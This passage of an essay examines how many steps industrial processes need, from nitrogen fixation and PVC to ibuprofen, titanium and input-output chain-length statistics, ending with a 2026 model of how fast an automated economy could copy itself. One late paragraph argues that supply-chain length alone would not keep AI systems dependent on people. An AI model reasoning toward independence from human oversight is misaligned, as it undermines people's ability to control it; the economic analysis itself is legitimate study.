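Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but most plants can use it only after something has combined ("fixed") it with other elements. Three industrial methods of fixing nitrogen competed in the early twentieth century, and they required very different numbers of steps.

In 1905 the Norwegians Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde opened a plant that blew air through an electric arc. The heat combined nitrogen and oxygen into nitric oxide, which reacted with more oxygen and then with water to make nitric acid. Dissolving limestone in the acid gave calcium nitrate, a fertiliser. By the counting rule used for PVC, this takes seven steps: passing air through the arc, oxidising the gas, absorbing it in water, quarrying limestone, crushing it, dissolving it in the acid and drying the product.

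The German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro developed the cyanamide process at about the same time. It starts with calcium carbide, which is made and crushed in the same nine steps as in the PVC table. Two more steps, separating nitrogen from air and reacting it with the hot carbide, bring the total to 11. The product, calcium cyanamide, is itself a fertiliser.

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. At BASF's first plant, which opened in 1913, the hydrogen came from coke and steam. Making ammonia this way took nine steps: mining coal, washing it, baking it into coke, reacting the coke with steam, converting the resulting carbon monoxide, removing carbon dioxide, removing the last carbon monoxide, synthesising ammonia and separating it. Making calcium nitrate from the ammonia takes seven more steps, burning it to nitric oxide and then the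 last six steps of the arc process, for a total of 16.

The longest route, through ammonia synthesis, prevailed because it was the cheapest. The arc process used about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of nitric acid, which was affordable only near very cheap hydropower. Norway's own producer, Norsk Hydro, switched to ammonia synthesis in the late 1920s.

Competition pushed firms towards lower cost, so they chose Haber-Bosch even though it took nine more steps than the arc process, which also worked. If the task is to make calcium nitrate with any amount of energy, the arc process shows that Haber-Bosch was at least nine steps longer than necessary. The comparison doesn't show this if the task includes a limit on energy, because the arc process uses too much. A planner with plenty of electricity and few machines might reasonably prefer the arc process.

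### Coal chemistry after the war, and the choice of reactor

Germany's division in 1945 split a single chemical industry in two. Western producers moved quickly from coal to oil and gas. In the United Nations Industrial Development Organization's collection *International Comparisons of Interindustry Data* (1969), Hans Wittmeyer measures this shift in the few simple substances from which thousands of organic chemical products are made. By carbon content, the share of these substances that came from oil and gas in West Germany rose from 24 per cent in 1957 to 50 per cent in 1961 and 76.5 per cent in 1964.

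East Germany had lignite but little hard currency to buy oil. It planned to switch to oil when Soviet supplies became available, but turned back towards lignite when those supplies tightened in the early 1980s. The works at Schkopau, near Halle, ran carbide furnaces until after the Berlin Wall fell. The East and West German industries used the same chemistry textbooks and, at first, the same kinds of plants, so trade and politics explain the difference better than any technical accident.

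South Africa was also rich in coal and short of oil, but it used a different process. The state founded the company Sasol in 1950, and its first plant began turning coal into liquid fuels in 1955. The plant gasified coal and rebuilt the gas into longer molecules by the Fischer-Tropsch process, invented in Germany in the 1920s. The government expanded Sasol because it feared an oil embargo, and later because of the oil shocks of the 1970s. Sasol's process can also supply ethylene for plastics, so one coal-rich country could make plastics from ethylene while East Germany kept using acetylene.

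Even within western Europe, countries made acetylene from different mixes of raw materials, and so with quite different equipment. In Wittmeyer's 1964 figures, oil and gas supplied two-thirds of the acetylene in Italy's organic chemical industry but under a fifth in France's.

Accident probably had more influence on nuclear power. Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow their neutrons and carry away heat. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this light-water design dominates, although experts considered it inferior to others, because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. The design had a large lead by the time a civilian market appeared. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, agrees that light water was not an obvious choice and that factors outside the technology mostly decided it. In the first years of civilian nuclear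 power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

This is the mechanism in Arthur's model, with a navy as the first adopter. However, we can learn little from it about the length of the supply web. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, so the fuel industry has to turn the uranium into a gas, enrich it and turn it back into a solid. A heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium and avoid these three steps, but it needs heavy water, which producers have to concentrate from ordinary water and distil to the required purity. Cowan's claim that light-water reactors are inferior is about their technical and economic merits, and a reactor can be inferior in those ways without having a longer supply web.

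### Comparing whole economies

Single products might be unrepresentative, so comparisons of whole economies are useful. An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives a coefficient, such as the 20 cents of steel in a dollar of machinery. *International Comparisons of the Structure of Production* (Chenery and Watanabe, 1958) compared such tables for the United States, Japan, Norway and Italy.

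Hollis Chenery and Tsunehiko Watanabe used two ratios for each industry: the share of its output's value spent on purchased inputs, and the share of demand for its product that came from other industries. The second ratio let them separate industries that mostly supply other industries from those that mostly serve final buyers. In his later survey in the UNIDO volume, Watanabe reported that other industries accounted for about 78 per cent of the demand for iron and steel, but only 12 per cent of the demand for clothing.

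They also rearranged each table so that, as far as possible, every industry sold only to industries further down the list, as cotton growers sell to textile mills and textile mills to clothing makers. Sales back up the list made up 1.9 per cent of transactions in Italy, 4.2 per cent in Norway, 5.4 per cent in the United States and 5.7 per cent in Japan. Four countries with different resources and histories thus had a similar overall order of production.

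For individual industries, Chenery and Watanabe measured the difference between countries *k* and *l* in industry *j* as

*d* = Σ|*a*ᵏ − *a*ˡ| ÷ ½Σ(*a*ᵏ + *a*ˡ)

where each *a* is the coefficient for one input and the sums run over all of them. Suppose one country's bakers spend 30 cents per dollar of output on flour and 10 on fuel, while another's spend 20 on each. The differences add up to 20 cents, the average total is 40, and *d* is 0.5. Identical industries score 0, and industries with no inputs in common score 2. Manufacturing turned out to be significantly more alike across the four countries than other sectors were.

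Watanabe then tested whether, across 15 countries from India to the United States, an industry's spending on each main input rose in exact proportion to its output. The data were compatible with this in seven of the 15 industries he tested, including textiles, chemicals and machinery, but not in agriculture, mining or electricity, where one would expect climate and geology to matter. With only 15 countries, failing to reject the hypothesis is fairly weak support for it.

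The foreword to the UNIDO volume qualifies these findings. Many of the comparisons used about 20 sectors or fewer, and the similarity was in the general pattern, not in the size of individual coefficients. For practical planning, the foreword calls such similarity "superficial rather than fundamental". Economists have since assembled harmonised tables for 33 countries with 48 sectors, but those who use them still expect countries to make similar goods with different technologies, partly because wages and other costs differ.

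Even a perfect match between two tables would not show the number of steps. Both PVC routes lie mostly inside the chemical sector. A table would show that plants on one route buy coal and plants on the other buy gas, but a plant with 20 steps and a plant with 40 could spend the same share of their revenue on each input. The order of sectors is also nearly a physical necessity, since nobody can sew a shirt without cloth. Any industrial economy would have that order, whether or not it carried a large excess.

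### Histories with common ancestors

All the industries in these comparisons come from one international tradition of engineering. China's carbide plants still use the older acetylene route to vinyl chloride, which Western producers used before cheap ethylene became plentiful in the 1950s. China's ethylene plants use methods that foreign firms such as Westlake Vinnolit license around the world. East and West Germany inherited the same industry, South Africa imported a German process, and the early reactor programmes drew on the same wartime physics.

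The PVC routes also share seven identical steps, four to make dry chlorine and three to turn vinyl chloride into powder. Comparing the routes can't reveal any surplus in those steps. Without them, the counts are still close, at 16 and 15, but this is one pair of routes and a gap of five would not have been surprising.

Competition is another reason to expect the surviving routes to have roughly similar lengths, even if all of them are far longer than the minimum. Two routes can coexist for decades only if their costs are close enough for local prices to decide between them, and cost is somewhat related to length. A route with three times as many expensive steps would have disappeared, as the arc process did, though for a different reason.

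The near-tie in PVC is therefore consistent with the accumulation view. A large difference would have been harder to explain. If one country made PVC of the same quality in 12 steps, from equally common raw materials and with similar yields and energy use, the 22-step route would have at least ten surplus steps. The nitrogen routes come closest to such a case, but the shorter process failed because it used too much energy.

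## Redesigns that removed steps, and shortcuts that failed

The arc process for fixing nitrogen was shorter than Haber-Bosch but used far too much electricity. In the early 1980s, Eastman Chemical started up a process in Tennessee that is much better evidence of excess complexity, because it made the same product as a longer process without such a penalty.

### One column in place of ten units

Eastman needed methyl acetate, which it turned into acetic anhydride. Methyl acetate forms when acetic acid reacts with methanol:

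CH₃COOH + CH₃OH ⇌ CH₃COOCH₃ + H₂O

The reaction also runs backwards, so it stops before the raw materials are used up. Huss, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *Reactive distillation for methyl acetate production*, give its equilibrium constant as

K = 2.32 exp(782.98/T)

where T is the temperature in kelvin. At 330 K, roughly the boiling point of methyl acetate, K is about 25. If the liquids mixed ideally and the plant started with equal amounts of each, the fraction converted, *x*, would satisfy *x*²/(1 − *x*)² = 25, so *x* = 5/6. A sixth of both raw materials would be left over. (The real liquids don't mix ideally, so this is only a rough figure.)

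Methyl acetate forms azeotropes with both water and methanol, mixtures that boil without changing composition, so ordinary distillation can't separate them. Older plants dealt with this by using a series of columns. A review of reactive distillation by Ross Taylor and Rajamani Krishna (2000) shows the conventional process as one reactor followed by nine distillation columns.

*Reactive distillation process for the production of methyl acetate* (Agreda and Partin, 1984) describes a single column that both makes and purifies methyl acetate. Acetic acid enters near the top and flows down, while methanol enters near the bottom and rises as vapour. They react where they meet, with sulphuric acid as the catalyst. Methyl acetate leaves at the top and water at the bottom, and removing both products as they form drives the reaction almost to completion. Above the reaction zone, the descending acetic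 acid also washes out water and methanol, which would otherwise leave with the methyl acetate as azeotropes.

This is probably the clearest case for the accumulation view. The product and the raw materials stayed the same, and the column used no new physical principle. Engineers had given each task its own vessel out of habit. Eastman was also building a new plant, so it had no old columns to scrap.

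The column is harder to control than the units it replaced. Operators of a distillation column return some of the condensed product to the top, and the reflux ratio is the amount returned divided by the amount drawn off. In an ordinary column, a higher ratio usually gives a purer product. In one design that Huss and colleagues calculated, the column works only at ratios between about 1.3 and 2.8, and raising or lowering the ratio from its best setting makes the product less pure. An operator therefore needs a subtler control scheme, but this adds only a few instruments, far less equipment than the nine columns it replaced.

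By the PVC counting rule, the saving is only from two steps to one, because the nine columns count as a single step.

Reactive distillation is attractive only if the reaction and the distillation suit the same process conditions, according to a BASF-linked discussion in Chemical Processing. A plant with a separate reactor can choose the best temperature for each step. Ethylene dichloride splits into vinyl chloride at about 500°C but boils at 84°C, so a PVC producer couldn't easily merge the two steps.

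### Ibuprofen, from six reactions to three

The painkiller ibuprofen has a similar history, except that the shorter route depended on newer chemistry. According to EPA's *Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge*, the BHC Company replaced six chemical steps with three. The share of the raw materials' atoms that ended up in the drug rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. BHC began production in Texas in 1992.

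Both routes start from isobutylbenzene and attach an acetyl group to it. The resulting ketone is one carbon atom short of ibuprofen. In the original route, developed by the British firm Boots, chemists added a fragment with two extra carbons and then removed one as carbon dioxide. They next brought in nitrogen with hydroxylamine, only to remove it again two reactions later. The BHC route inserts the missing carbon directly:

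1. C₁₀H₁₄ + C₄H₆O₃ → C₁₂H₁₆O + C₂H₄O₂
2. C₁₂H₁₆O + H₂ → C₁₂H₁₈O
3. C₁₂H₁₈O + CO → C₁₃H₁₈O₂

The only by-product in these equations is acetic acid, from the first reaction. The inputs weigh 266 units and the ibuprofen weighs 206, or 77 per cent of that weight, which agrees with EPA's rounded figure. Counting the recovered acetic acid as useful raises the share to almost 100 per cent.

Boots patented ibuprofen in the 1960s, when the third reaction was probably not yet feasible. Monsanto discovered its rhodium catalyst for adding carbon monoxide to methanol in 1968, and industrial chemists spent the following decade learning to use such catalysts. A chemist at Celanese, which made acetic acid this way, thought of the ibuprofen route in a few minutes one evening in 1984, after a conference talk, but finding a good catalyst took longer. An earlier Japanese attempt at the third reaction, using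 palladium, had yielded only 17 per cent.

So an industry can acquire excess without anyone adding a step, because new knowledge lowers the minimum, M, while the existing process stays the same. The six-step route may have had little excess by the standards of 1960s chemistry, but by the mid-1980s it had at least three surplus reactions. Drug makers also had less reason to look for them than makers of bulk chemicals, because drugs sold at high margins and the wasted materials were a small part of the price.

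Celanese also kept an old plant running for decades after opening a better one. From 1952, it made acetic acid in Pampa, Texas, by oxidising butane, which produced a mixture that needed many columns to separate. In 1975, it opened a plant that used Monsanto's more selective process. But it rebuilt parts of the Pampa plant after an explosion in the 1980s and ran it until about 2009.

The ibuprofen redesign halved the number of reactions but not the number of distinct inputs. Apart from water and isobutylbenzene, the textbook version of the Boots route uses about six reagents: acetic anhydride, aluminium chloride, ethyl chloroacetate, sodium ethoxide, an acid and hydroxylamine. The BHC route uses about seven, counting catalysts: acetic anhydride, hydrogen fluoride, hydrogen, nickel, carbon monoxide, a palladium compound and hydrochloric acid. It recycles over 99.9 per cent of the hydrogen fluoride,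 but hydrogen fluoride is dangerous and corrosive and requires a specially built plant.

### Fewer parts in engines and cars

Manufacturers of engines and cars have cut part counts by much larger factors. The fuel nozzle of the LEAP jet engine used to be an assembly of about 20 pieces. GE now prints it as one, by melting metal powder with a laser, layer by layer. GE says that 12 printed parts replace 855 conventional ones in a later turboprop. Tesla replaced about 70 pieces of a car's rear underbody with two aluminium castings, and later with one. The manufacturers supplied these figures and chose which parts to publicise.

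Joining 70 pieces also takes at least 69 welds, rivets or glued seams. Replacing the pieces with a single casting removes those joins and the fixtures that hold the pieces in place.

Most of the joints existed because of the available tools. A stamping press can make only fairly simple shapes from sheet metal, so a complicated part had to be assembled from many stampings. Casting the rear underbody in one piece required a press with a clamping force of about 6,000 tonnes and an aluminium alloy that doesn't need heat treatment, which would distort such a large part. The reduction therefore came mainly from new tools and materials. Some of it came from relaxing the requirement that the car be easy to repair, since a repair shop can replace one damaged stamping more easily than a section of a large casting.

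Casting more of a car's underbody in one piece seems to be worthwhile only up to a point. Reuters reported in 2024 that Tesla had dropped a plan to cast almost the whole underbody as a single piece and would keep its three-part design.

### Personal computing in 20,000 lines

Software has no furnaces or stamping presses, so machinery can't be the reason an old design survives there. The Viewpoints Research Institute in California tried to find out how small a complete personal computing system could be. In *STEPS Toward Expressive Programming Systems*, Amelang, Freudenberg and colleagues (2011) set a limit of 20,000 lines of code for everything from documents, email and spreadsheets down to the instructions that run the processor. They compared this with existing systems of up to hundreds of millions of lines.

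They took one area at a time, found the mathematical relations that describe it, and designed a small programming language that could express those relations briefly. Then they wrote the program in that language. The graphics took 457 lines, including shading, shadows and the blending of transparent objects. They estimated that this was at most a hundredth of the length of other systems. They later shortened even this code, rewriting the main drawing formula in 45 lines instead of about 80.

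The system worked well enough for them to write and lay out their report in it, but it could not fully replace an ordinary computer. Amelang and colleagues considered the web badly designed and built an "alternative web" meant to give users the same experience. Their new version of TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, was unfinished. The system still relied on some outside code as scaffolding, and they warned that until this code was removed, people could draw only relative conclusions about the system's size.

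Leaving out the existing web makes the task much smaller, because a browser has to display billions of pages written under many generations of rules. That work is essential, in Brooks's sense, only for a programmer who can't change the web. A commercial system would also need more code to support different hardware and many human languages, and to defend against attackers.

The graphics code is better evidence of excess, because its task is closer to the usual one. Amelang and colleagues were surprised by how much they achieved with ordinary good practice, such as dividing the system into sensible modules, without any deep new mathematics. Kay, the computer scientist behind the project, also considered how low the total could go, and thought that 2,000 lines "probably exceeds some intrinsic mathematical limit". This was a guess, but one of the few attempts in these cases to estimate the minimum.

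### Why titanium still takes the long way round

Titanium makes up about half a per cent of the earth's crust, and its ore is an oxide. It would be simplest to pull the oxygen off and keep the metal. Producers instead use a process that William Kroll, a metallurgist from Luxembourg, developed in the 1930s. They first convert the oxide to a chloride:

TiO₂ + 2Cl₂ + C → TiCl₄ + CO₂

They distil this chloride to purify it and then react it with molten magnesium in a sealed vessel:

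TiCl₄ + 2Mg → Ti + 2MgCl₂

The product is a porous lump called sponge. Producers heat it under vacuum for days to drive off leftover magnesium and salt, and then crush it. They also split the magnesium chloride with electricity to reuse the magnesium and chlorine. The process works in batches and occupies each vessel for a long time.

In 2000, George Chen, Derek Fray and Tom Farthing at Cambridge reported what looked like a one-step alternative. They used a pellet of titanium oxide as the negative electrode in molten calcium chloride at around 900°C. The current turned the pellet's oxygen into ions, which travelled through the salt to a carbon electrode and left as carbon oxides. The pellet became titanium without melting.

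Removing oxygen from titanium is chemically difficult because the metal dissolves it. Solid titanium can hold about 14 per cent of its weight in oxygen, but aerospace alloys usually allow only about 0.2 per cent, because more makes them brittle. The last of the oxygen is the hardest to remove, and it has to diffuse out through solid metal. Some of the current also passes through the salt without removing oxygen, and stray carbon can contaminate the product.

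The wasted current greatly increases the energy needed. Reducing the oxide to metal takes four electrons per titanium atom, or about 2,240 ampere-hours per kilogram of titanium. At 3 volts, that is 6.7 kilowatt-hours if every electron contributes to the reduction, but 27 if only a quarter do.

The process also takes more than one step. Impurities in the pellet tend to stay in the metal, so a producer of high-grade titanium needs very pure oxide. Producers commonly get it by chlorinating the ore, distilling the chloride and burning it back to oxide, and the first two of these steps are also the first two in Kroll's process. Electrolysis, washing and drying bring the total to six steps by the PVC rule. Kroll's process also has six: chlorination, distillation, reduction, vacuum treatment, crushing and the recycling of magnesium chloride.

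Metalysis, the company founded to commercialise the Cambridge process, went into administration in 2019 and continued under new owners, focusing more on specialised metal powders. Kroll's process still dominated titanium production in 2026. The most advanced challenger in the United States is IperionX, which has a plant in Virginia. It removes oxygen with magnesium in the presence of hydrogen, which weakens the bond between titanium and oxygen. The plant has used titanium scrap, so it has not had to refine ore. In 2025 the US Department of Defense committed up to $47 million to expanding the plant, with a target of 1,400 tonnes a year in 2027. World output of titanium sponge is over 300,000 tonnes a year, so even at its target the plant would add less than half a per cent.

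### Why carbon doesn't smelt aluminium

Ironmakers strip the oxygen from their ore with carbon, and for over a century metallurgists have tried to do the same with aluminium. Producers currently refine bauxite into pure alumina, dissolve it in a molten fluoride salt at about 960°C and split it by electrolysis, as Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered in 1886. The carbon shortcut would be

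Al₂O₃ + 3C → 2Al + 3CO

A reaction like this becomes favourable above the temperature at which its heat requirement, ΔH, equals T times its gain in entropy, ΔS. Standard tables give a ΔH of about 1,344 kilojoules and a ΔS of about 0.582 kilojoules per kelvin. So

T = 1,344 ÷ 0.582 ≈ 2,310 K

or about 2,040°C. The same rough calculation for iron ore gives only about 630°C.

The process is difficult because of side reactions, not high temperature alone, since carbide furnaces run nearly as hot. Aluminium reacts with carbon to form aluminium carbide, which dissolves in the metal. Some aluminium also escapes as vapour, partly as a gaseous oxide, and when this cools it reacts with carbon monoxide and turns back into alumina and carbide.

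Designers responded by adding stages. A typical scheme replaces the single reaction with four steps: making a molten mixture of alumina and carbide in one chamber, producing metal in a hotter one, recovering the vapours in a third, and removing carbon from the metal. Electrolysis takes three steps: mixing the carbon electrodes, baking them and splitting the alumina. Both processes start with the same refined alumina. Pechiney, Reynolds and Alcoa all worked on carbon reduction, and Alcoa tested a furnace with the Norwegian firm Elkem, but none of this led to a lasting commercial industry.

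### Lock-in or physics

If old processes survive because switching is expensive, a newcomer with no old plant should choose something else. Chinese producers now make more than half of the world's titanium sponge. They built most of their capacity in this century, long after the Cambridge announcement, and still chose Kroll's process. Titanium is also expensive, so anyone with a cheaper method would have had a large incentive to use it.

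This makes sunk capital a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out lock-in. Kroll's process has had some 80 years of improvement, and its rivals have had far less. Aircraft makers take years to approve a new source of metal, and in the meantime the new producer has to survive on smaller markets. These are the advantages of adoption in Arthur's model.

The aluminium case depends less on markets. The carbide and the escaping vapour cause trouble in the furnace itself, and would do so even if nobody had ever built an electrolysis cell. But these are physical obstacles to one particular route, and they tell us little about the others. IperionX's use of hydrogen shows that a chemical obstacle may have a way round it that takes decades to find. These failures do show that a one-step equation is a bad guide to the minimum complexity of a process. Much of what looks like a detour in Kroll's process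 is purification, which the direct route still has to do somewhere else.

### Complexity that moves upstream

The integrated circuit is the standard example of complexity moving from assembly to the manufacture of components. The CDC 1604, a large computer of 1960, had about 25,000 transistors and 100,000 diodes, which workers had to mount and connect. At the end of the 1950s, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce showed how to make many components and their connections in one piece of semiconductor. A single chip can now hold billions of transistors, but making an advanced chip takes over a thousand process steps, and its finest patterns need a lithography machine with about 100,000 parts.

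The modern chip does far more than the CDC 1604, so it would be wrong to weigh all of that against the parts removed from the older computer. For the same task, the early integrated circuit was probably a real simplification. Manufacturers already made individual transistors by coating, patterning, etching and doping a wafer. They then cut the wafer up, put each transistor in its own case, tested it and soldered it to others. The first commercial integrated circuits used much the same wafer process and avoided most of the separate casing and soldering. The longer chain of equipment came as engineers kept demanding smaller and faster circuits, much as they had kept demanding more from the jet engine.

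A fair test of any redesign is whether the whole supply web has fewer operations afterwards. Suppose a new machine adds *u* operations upstream, for making its parts and materials, and removes *p* operations from each of *n* different products. The web gets shorter only if

*np* > *u*

If a metal printer adds 300 upstream operations (an invented figure) and saves 20 for each design it makes, it reduces the total number of operations once it has made more than 15 designs. A web that already produces lasers and control computers for other purposes needs fewer new upstream operations, so *u* is smaller.

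| Redesign | Removed | Added elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl acetate column | Nine of ten main units | Subtler control |
| Ibuprofen | Three of six reactions | Palladium and nickel catalysts, equipment for hydrogen fluoride |
| Printed fuel nozzle | About 19 of 20 pieces, and their joins | Fine metal powder, laser printer, finishing, internal inspection |
| Cast rear underbody | About 69 of 70 pieces, and their joins | Very large press and dies, special alloy, trimming, inspection |

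The methyl acetate column passes easily because it needs less equipment of every kind except instruments. The large casting probably passes too. Each of the 70 stampings it replaces needed its own dies, and joining them took robots and fixtures, so the new press also replaces a lot of machinery. The press makes the same part hundreds of thousands of times, which lowers the cost but not the number of steps.

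It is less certain that printing the nozzle shortens the web. Someone has to melt the alloy, spray it into fine droplets with inert gas and sieve the powder. After printing, the part may need heat treatment, machining and a scan for hidden flaws. The web could easily be longer than before if people printed only nozzles, but it would probably be shorter if they printed hundreds of designs. A small industrial base that makes few different products would therefore gain less from printing by this measure, although one printer might replace several other kinds of machine.

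### Which redesigns get reported

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how much unnecessary complexity industry has. Prize committees and journals favour redesigns that worked, and engineers start with the processes that most obviously need simplifying. Suppose that, of 100 processes of equal length, 10 could lose 70 per cent of their steps and the other 90 could lose 10 per cent. If engineers redesign only those 10, the published cases will show an average reduction of 70 per cent, but the average possible across all 100 is 16 per cent.

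The Celanese laboratory behind the ibuprofen route also worked on three other projects of a kind that usually goes unreported. Of the four, only the ibuprofen project became known for halving the number of steps. In the same years, the laboratory's chemists spent a long time on a new process for the chemical 1,3-propanediol but never found a catalyst that was productive and stable enough. They also developed a new route to the painkiller paracetamol, using the same hydrogen fluoride technology. Celanese opened a plant for it in 1990 and closed it in 2001 because it couldn't compete. The third project improved the acetic acid process by cutting the water in the reactor, which relieved an overloaded drying column but left the basic sequence of operations unchanged.

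Some selection works in the other direction. Firms keep many improvements secret, and engineers don't win prizes for leaving a step out of the first design. The failures in this section are also unusual, because people keep trying to shorten titanium and aluminium production, where the rewards are large and the chemistry is difficult. A cheap filter in an ordinary plant may be much easier to remove, but an attempt to remove it is unlikely to attract a research programme or be published.

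## What production statistics show about chain length and overhead

National accounts cover whole economies, including plants that nobody has tried to improve, whereas published redesigns are a selected sample. Economists can also estimate how many stages a product goes through before it reaches its final buyer, using the same input-output tables they use to compare countries.

### Stages weighted by cost

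Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, defines the number of stages in a good as one, for the plant that makes it, plus the stages in its inputs, each weighted by its share of the good's value:

N*ᵢ* = 1 + Σ*ⱼ* *a*ᵢⱼN*ⱼ*

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the amount spent on input *j* per dollar of good *i*. A good made by labour alone has one stage.

Suppose an economy has three industries (the figures are invented). Mines spend 20 cents of every dollar of output on spare parts, steelworks spend 50 cents on ore, and parts makers spend 40 cents on steel. The rest goes to wages and profits. Then

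N(ore) = 1 + 0.2 N(parts)

N(steel) = 1 + 0.5 N(ore)

N(parts) = 1 + 0.4 N(steel)

The industries form a loop, so the three equations have to be solved together. The solution is 1.33 stages for ore and 1.67 each for steel and parts.

Following a dollar spent on parts gives the same answer. Parts makers add 60 cents of its value, steelworks one stage back add 20 cents, and mines one stage further back add 16 cents. The mines spend the last 4 cents on spare parts, and that money is divided among the same stages in the same proportions. The average number of stages, weighted by the value added at each, is 1.67.

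Fally also proves that in an economy without foreign trade, the average chain length of final purchases equals total sales divided by GDP. If households in this example buy $96 of parts and nothing else, the three industries sell $160 of goods in total, and 160/96 is again 1.67.

### Shorter chains in the United States

Fally applied this measure to American tables from 1947 to 2002. The average was below two stages in every table except those for 1947 and 1958, and it fell by more than 10 per cent over the period. Part of the decline came from the growth of services, which usually have short chains. But the average for physical goods, excluding petroleum, also fell, from 2 to 1.6.

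Fally called this result surprising, since most people assume that production has become more fragmented. He found that changes in the relative prices of materials and finished goods had little effect except in the mid-1970s, when oil became expensive, and that imports also made little difference. Value shifted toward industries close to the final buyer, which tend to spend more on advertising and skilled staff and less on equipment, because they grew faster than industries further back.

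Judging by the values for individual industries, the measure of chain length seems to have little to do with complexity. Its decline is therefore weak evidence against the accumulation view, even though chains should get longer if industry keeps adding layers.

| Industry, United States, 1992 | Average stages |
|---|---|
| Meat packing | 3.49 |
| Cheese | 3.15 |
| Cars | 2.79 |
| Car parts | 2.40 |
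| All manufacturing | 2.19 |
| Services | 1.75 |

Meat packing scores higher on chain length than car making because a packer adds only about 11 cents to each dollar of meat. The rest of the value comes from earlier stages, so those stages count heavily in the score. Fally found that industries with a lot of research and development tend to have fewer stages than others.

One reason is that each plant counts as one stage in these tables. The thousand or more process steps in an advanced chip are a single stage if they all happen in one factory. Moving work between plants can therefore change the number of stages without changing the work. Suppose the steelworks in the example stop rolling their own steel and send it to separate rolling mills, and raw steel makes up 80 cents of each dollar of rolled steel. The number of stages in a spare part then rises from 1.67 to 2.

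How much work a firm does itself depends partly on business conditions. *A Coasian Model of International Production Chains* (Fally and Hillberry, 2018) describes firms that weigh the cost of dealing with suppliers against the difficulty of managing more tasks themselves. If dealing with suppliers gets cheaper, firms hand over more tasks, and the measured chain can lengthen even if the technology hasn't changed.

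Weighting by cost also hides long chains behind cheap inputs. If a reagent accounts for a tenth of a cent per dollar of product and has passed through 50 plants in a row, it adds at most 0.05 to the product's total. That figure greatly understates how much the 50 plants would matter to someone who had to build them.

The measure also ignores how many suppliers work side by side and how many distinct inputs they provide. A manufacturer that spends 60 cents per dollar on one input gets the same score as one that spends it on 60 different inputs, provided the inputs have the same number of stages. Related measures of an industry's distance from the final buyer set the distance between any two stages to one, which Antràs, Chor and colleagues (2012) acknowledge is ad hoc.

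Fally's equation leaves out machinery, which is probably its most serious gap for a supply web. Statisticians count the purchase of a lathe as investment, and therefore as a final purchase, so the equation covers the steel a factory uses up but not the lathe that cuts it or the machines that made the lathe.

More detailed tables would not solve these problems. Fally merged the American industries into much broader groups and found that the results changed by less than 1 per cent on average. This suggests that the average depends little on how finely the table divides industries, but even a table with a separate entry for every plant would leave out the steps inside each plant.

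### Longer chains and faster growth

McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, calculated chain length for 35 industries in each of 40 countries. Chinese chains were longer on average than American ones, mainly because Chinese industries spent a smaller share of their money on labour.

American farms are highly mechanised and buy a lot of fuel, fertiliser and other supplies, so their chains are about as long as those of manufacturers. Chinese farms relied more on labour. The measured chain ends at wages, but spending on fertiliser extends it to a chemical works and its suppliers. Mechanisation can therefore lengthen the chain, and would do so even in a country that had designed its farms from scratch.

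McNerney and colleagues were mainly interested in growth. If all three industries in the earlier example cut their unit costs by 1 per cent a year through better methods, the price of parts falls by about 1.67 per cent a year relative to wages, because parts makers benefit from the improvements in steel and ore as well as their own. In the data for 1995 to 2009, cheaper inputs lowered prices by 1.65 per cent a year on average, and an industry's own improvements lowered them by 1.06 per cent. Countries with longer chains in 1995 tended to grow faster afterwards (correlation 0.53).

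Longer chains can go with faster improvement even when the extra stages are useless. Suppose every steelworks sends its steel through a needless drying plant. As the drying plants become more efficient, they help lower the price of steel, but closing them would lower it further, all at once. McNerney and colleagues also point out that their analysis doesn't establish that long chains cause growth.

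Production statistics show that chain lengths change slowly. A typical country's average varied by only about 4 per cent around its mean over the years studied, while its growth rate varied enormously. Chain lengths could be this stable because industry is near its minimum complexity and technology dictates the length, but a surplus that nobody removes would be just as stable.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

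In 2026, Damon Binder used input-output tables to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. Unlike Fally's measure, his calculation includes machinery. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, discusses the results in an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

It works out the fastest steady growth possible when an economy reinvests everything it makes, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. With only one good, it would be

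*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*

where *a* is the amount of the good used up in making a dollar's worth of output, *d* is what it takes to replace worn-out equipment, and *b* is the value of the equipment needed. If these are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.60 (invented figures), 45 cents of every dollar is left for expansion, and each 60 cents of new equipment adds another dollar of yearly output. The economy grows at 0.75 a year and doubles in about 11 months.

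Binder's model does this for 398 American sectors at once, using tables for 2017. It finds the mix of output at which every sector can grow at the same rate:

*x* = A*x* + D*x* + *g*B*x*

Here *x* is the list of sector outputs. Tables A, D and B contain, respectively, the running inputs, replacements and equipment that each sector needs per dollar of output. Binder added two sectors, robots and computing, which take over the work people do now. He priced a robot body at $30,000 and used a mid-range estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

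He kept today's recipes in the first part of the series. With factories running at "emergency" levels, well above normal use, the economy could grow by about 0.79 a year. Poorer ores, a switch to costlier renewable electricity and construction delays reduced the growth rate to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. Running every plant around the clock would cut the doubling time to nine months. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling time would be between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

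These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries, with far more machinery and metal production than today's and no consumer goods. Binder estimates that the United States would need several years to reach that mix. He also ran a coarser version of the model for other rich countries and found similar growth rates.

So an automated economy might grow very fast even if its supply web were as long as today's. In this model, that weakens the argument that a long web would keep AI systems dependent on people, because if robots could do all the work, the web's length alone would not stop them from copying it.

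But the model measures the web in dollars, so a dollar of lithography equipment counts the same as a dollar of any other machinery in its sector, however many unusual parts it contains. One reader of the series objected that advanced chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year, because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that this was unlikely because chips make up too small a share of the capital, but he conceded that his model could miss a bottleneck within a larger sector.

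Length does affect the model through time. If new equipment takes *τ* years to come into use, and an economy without delays would grow at rate *k*, the growth rate becomes

*g* = *k*e^(−*gτ*)

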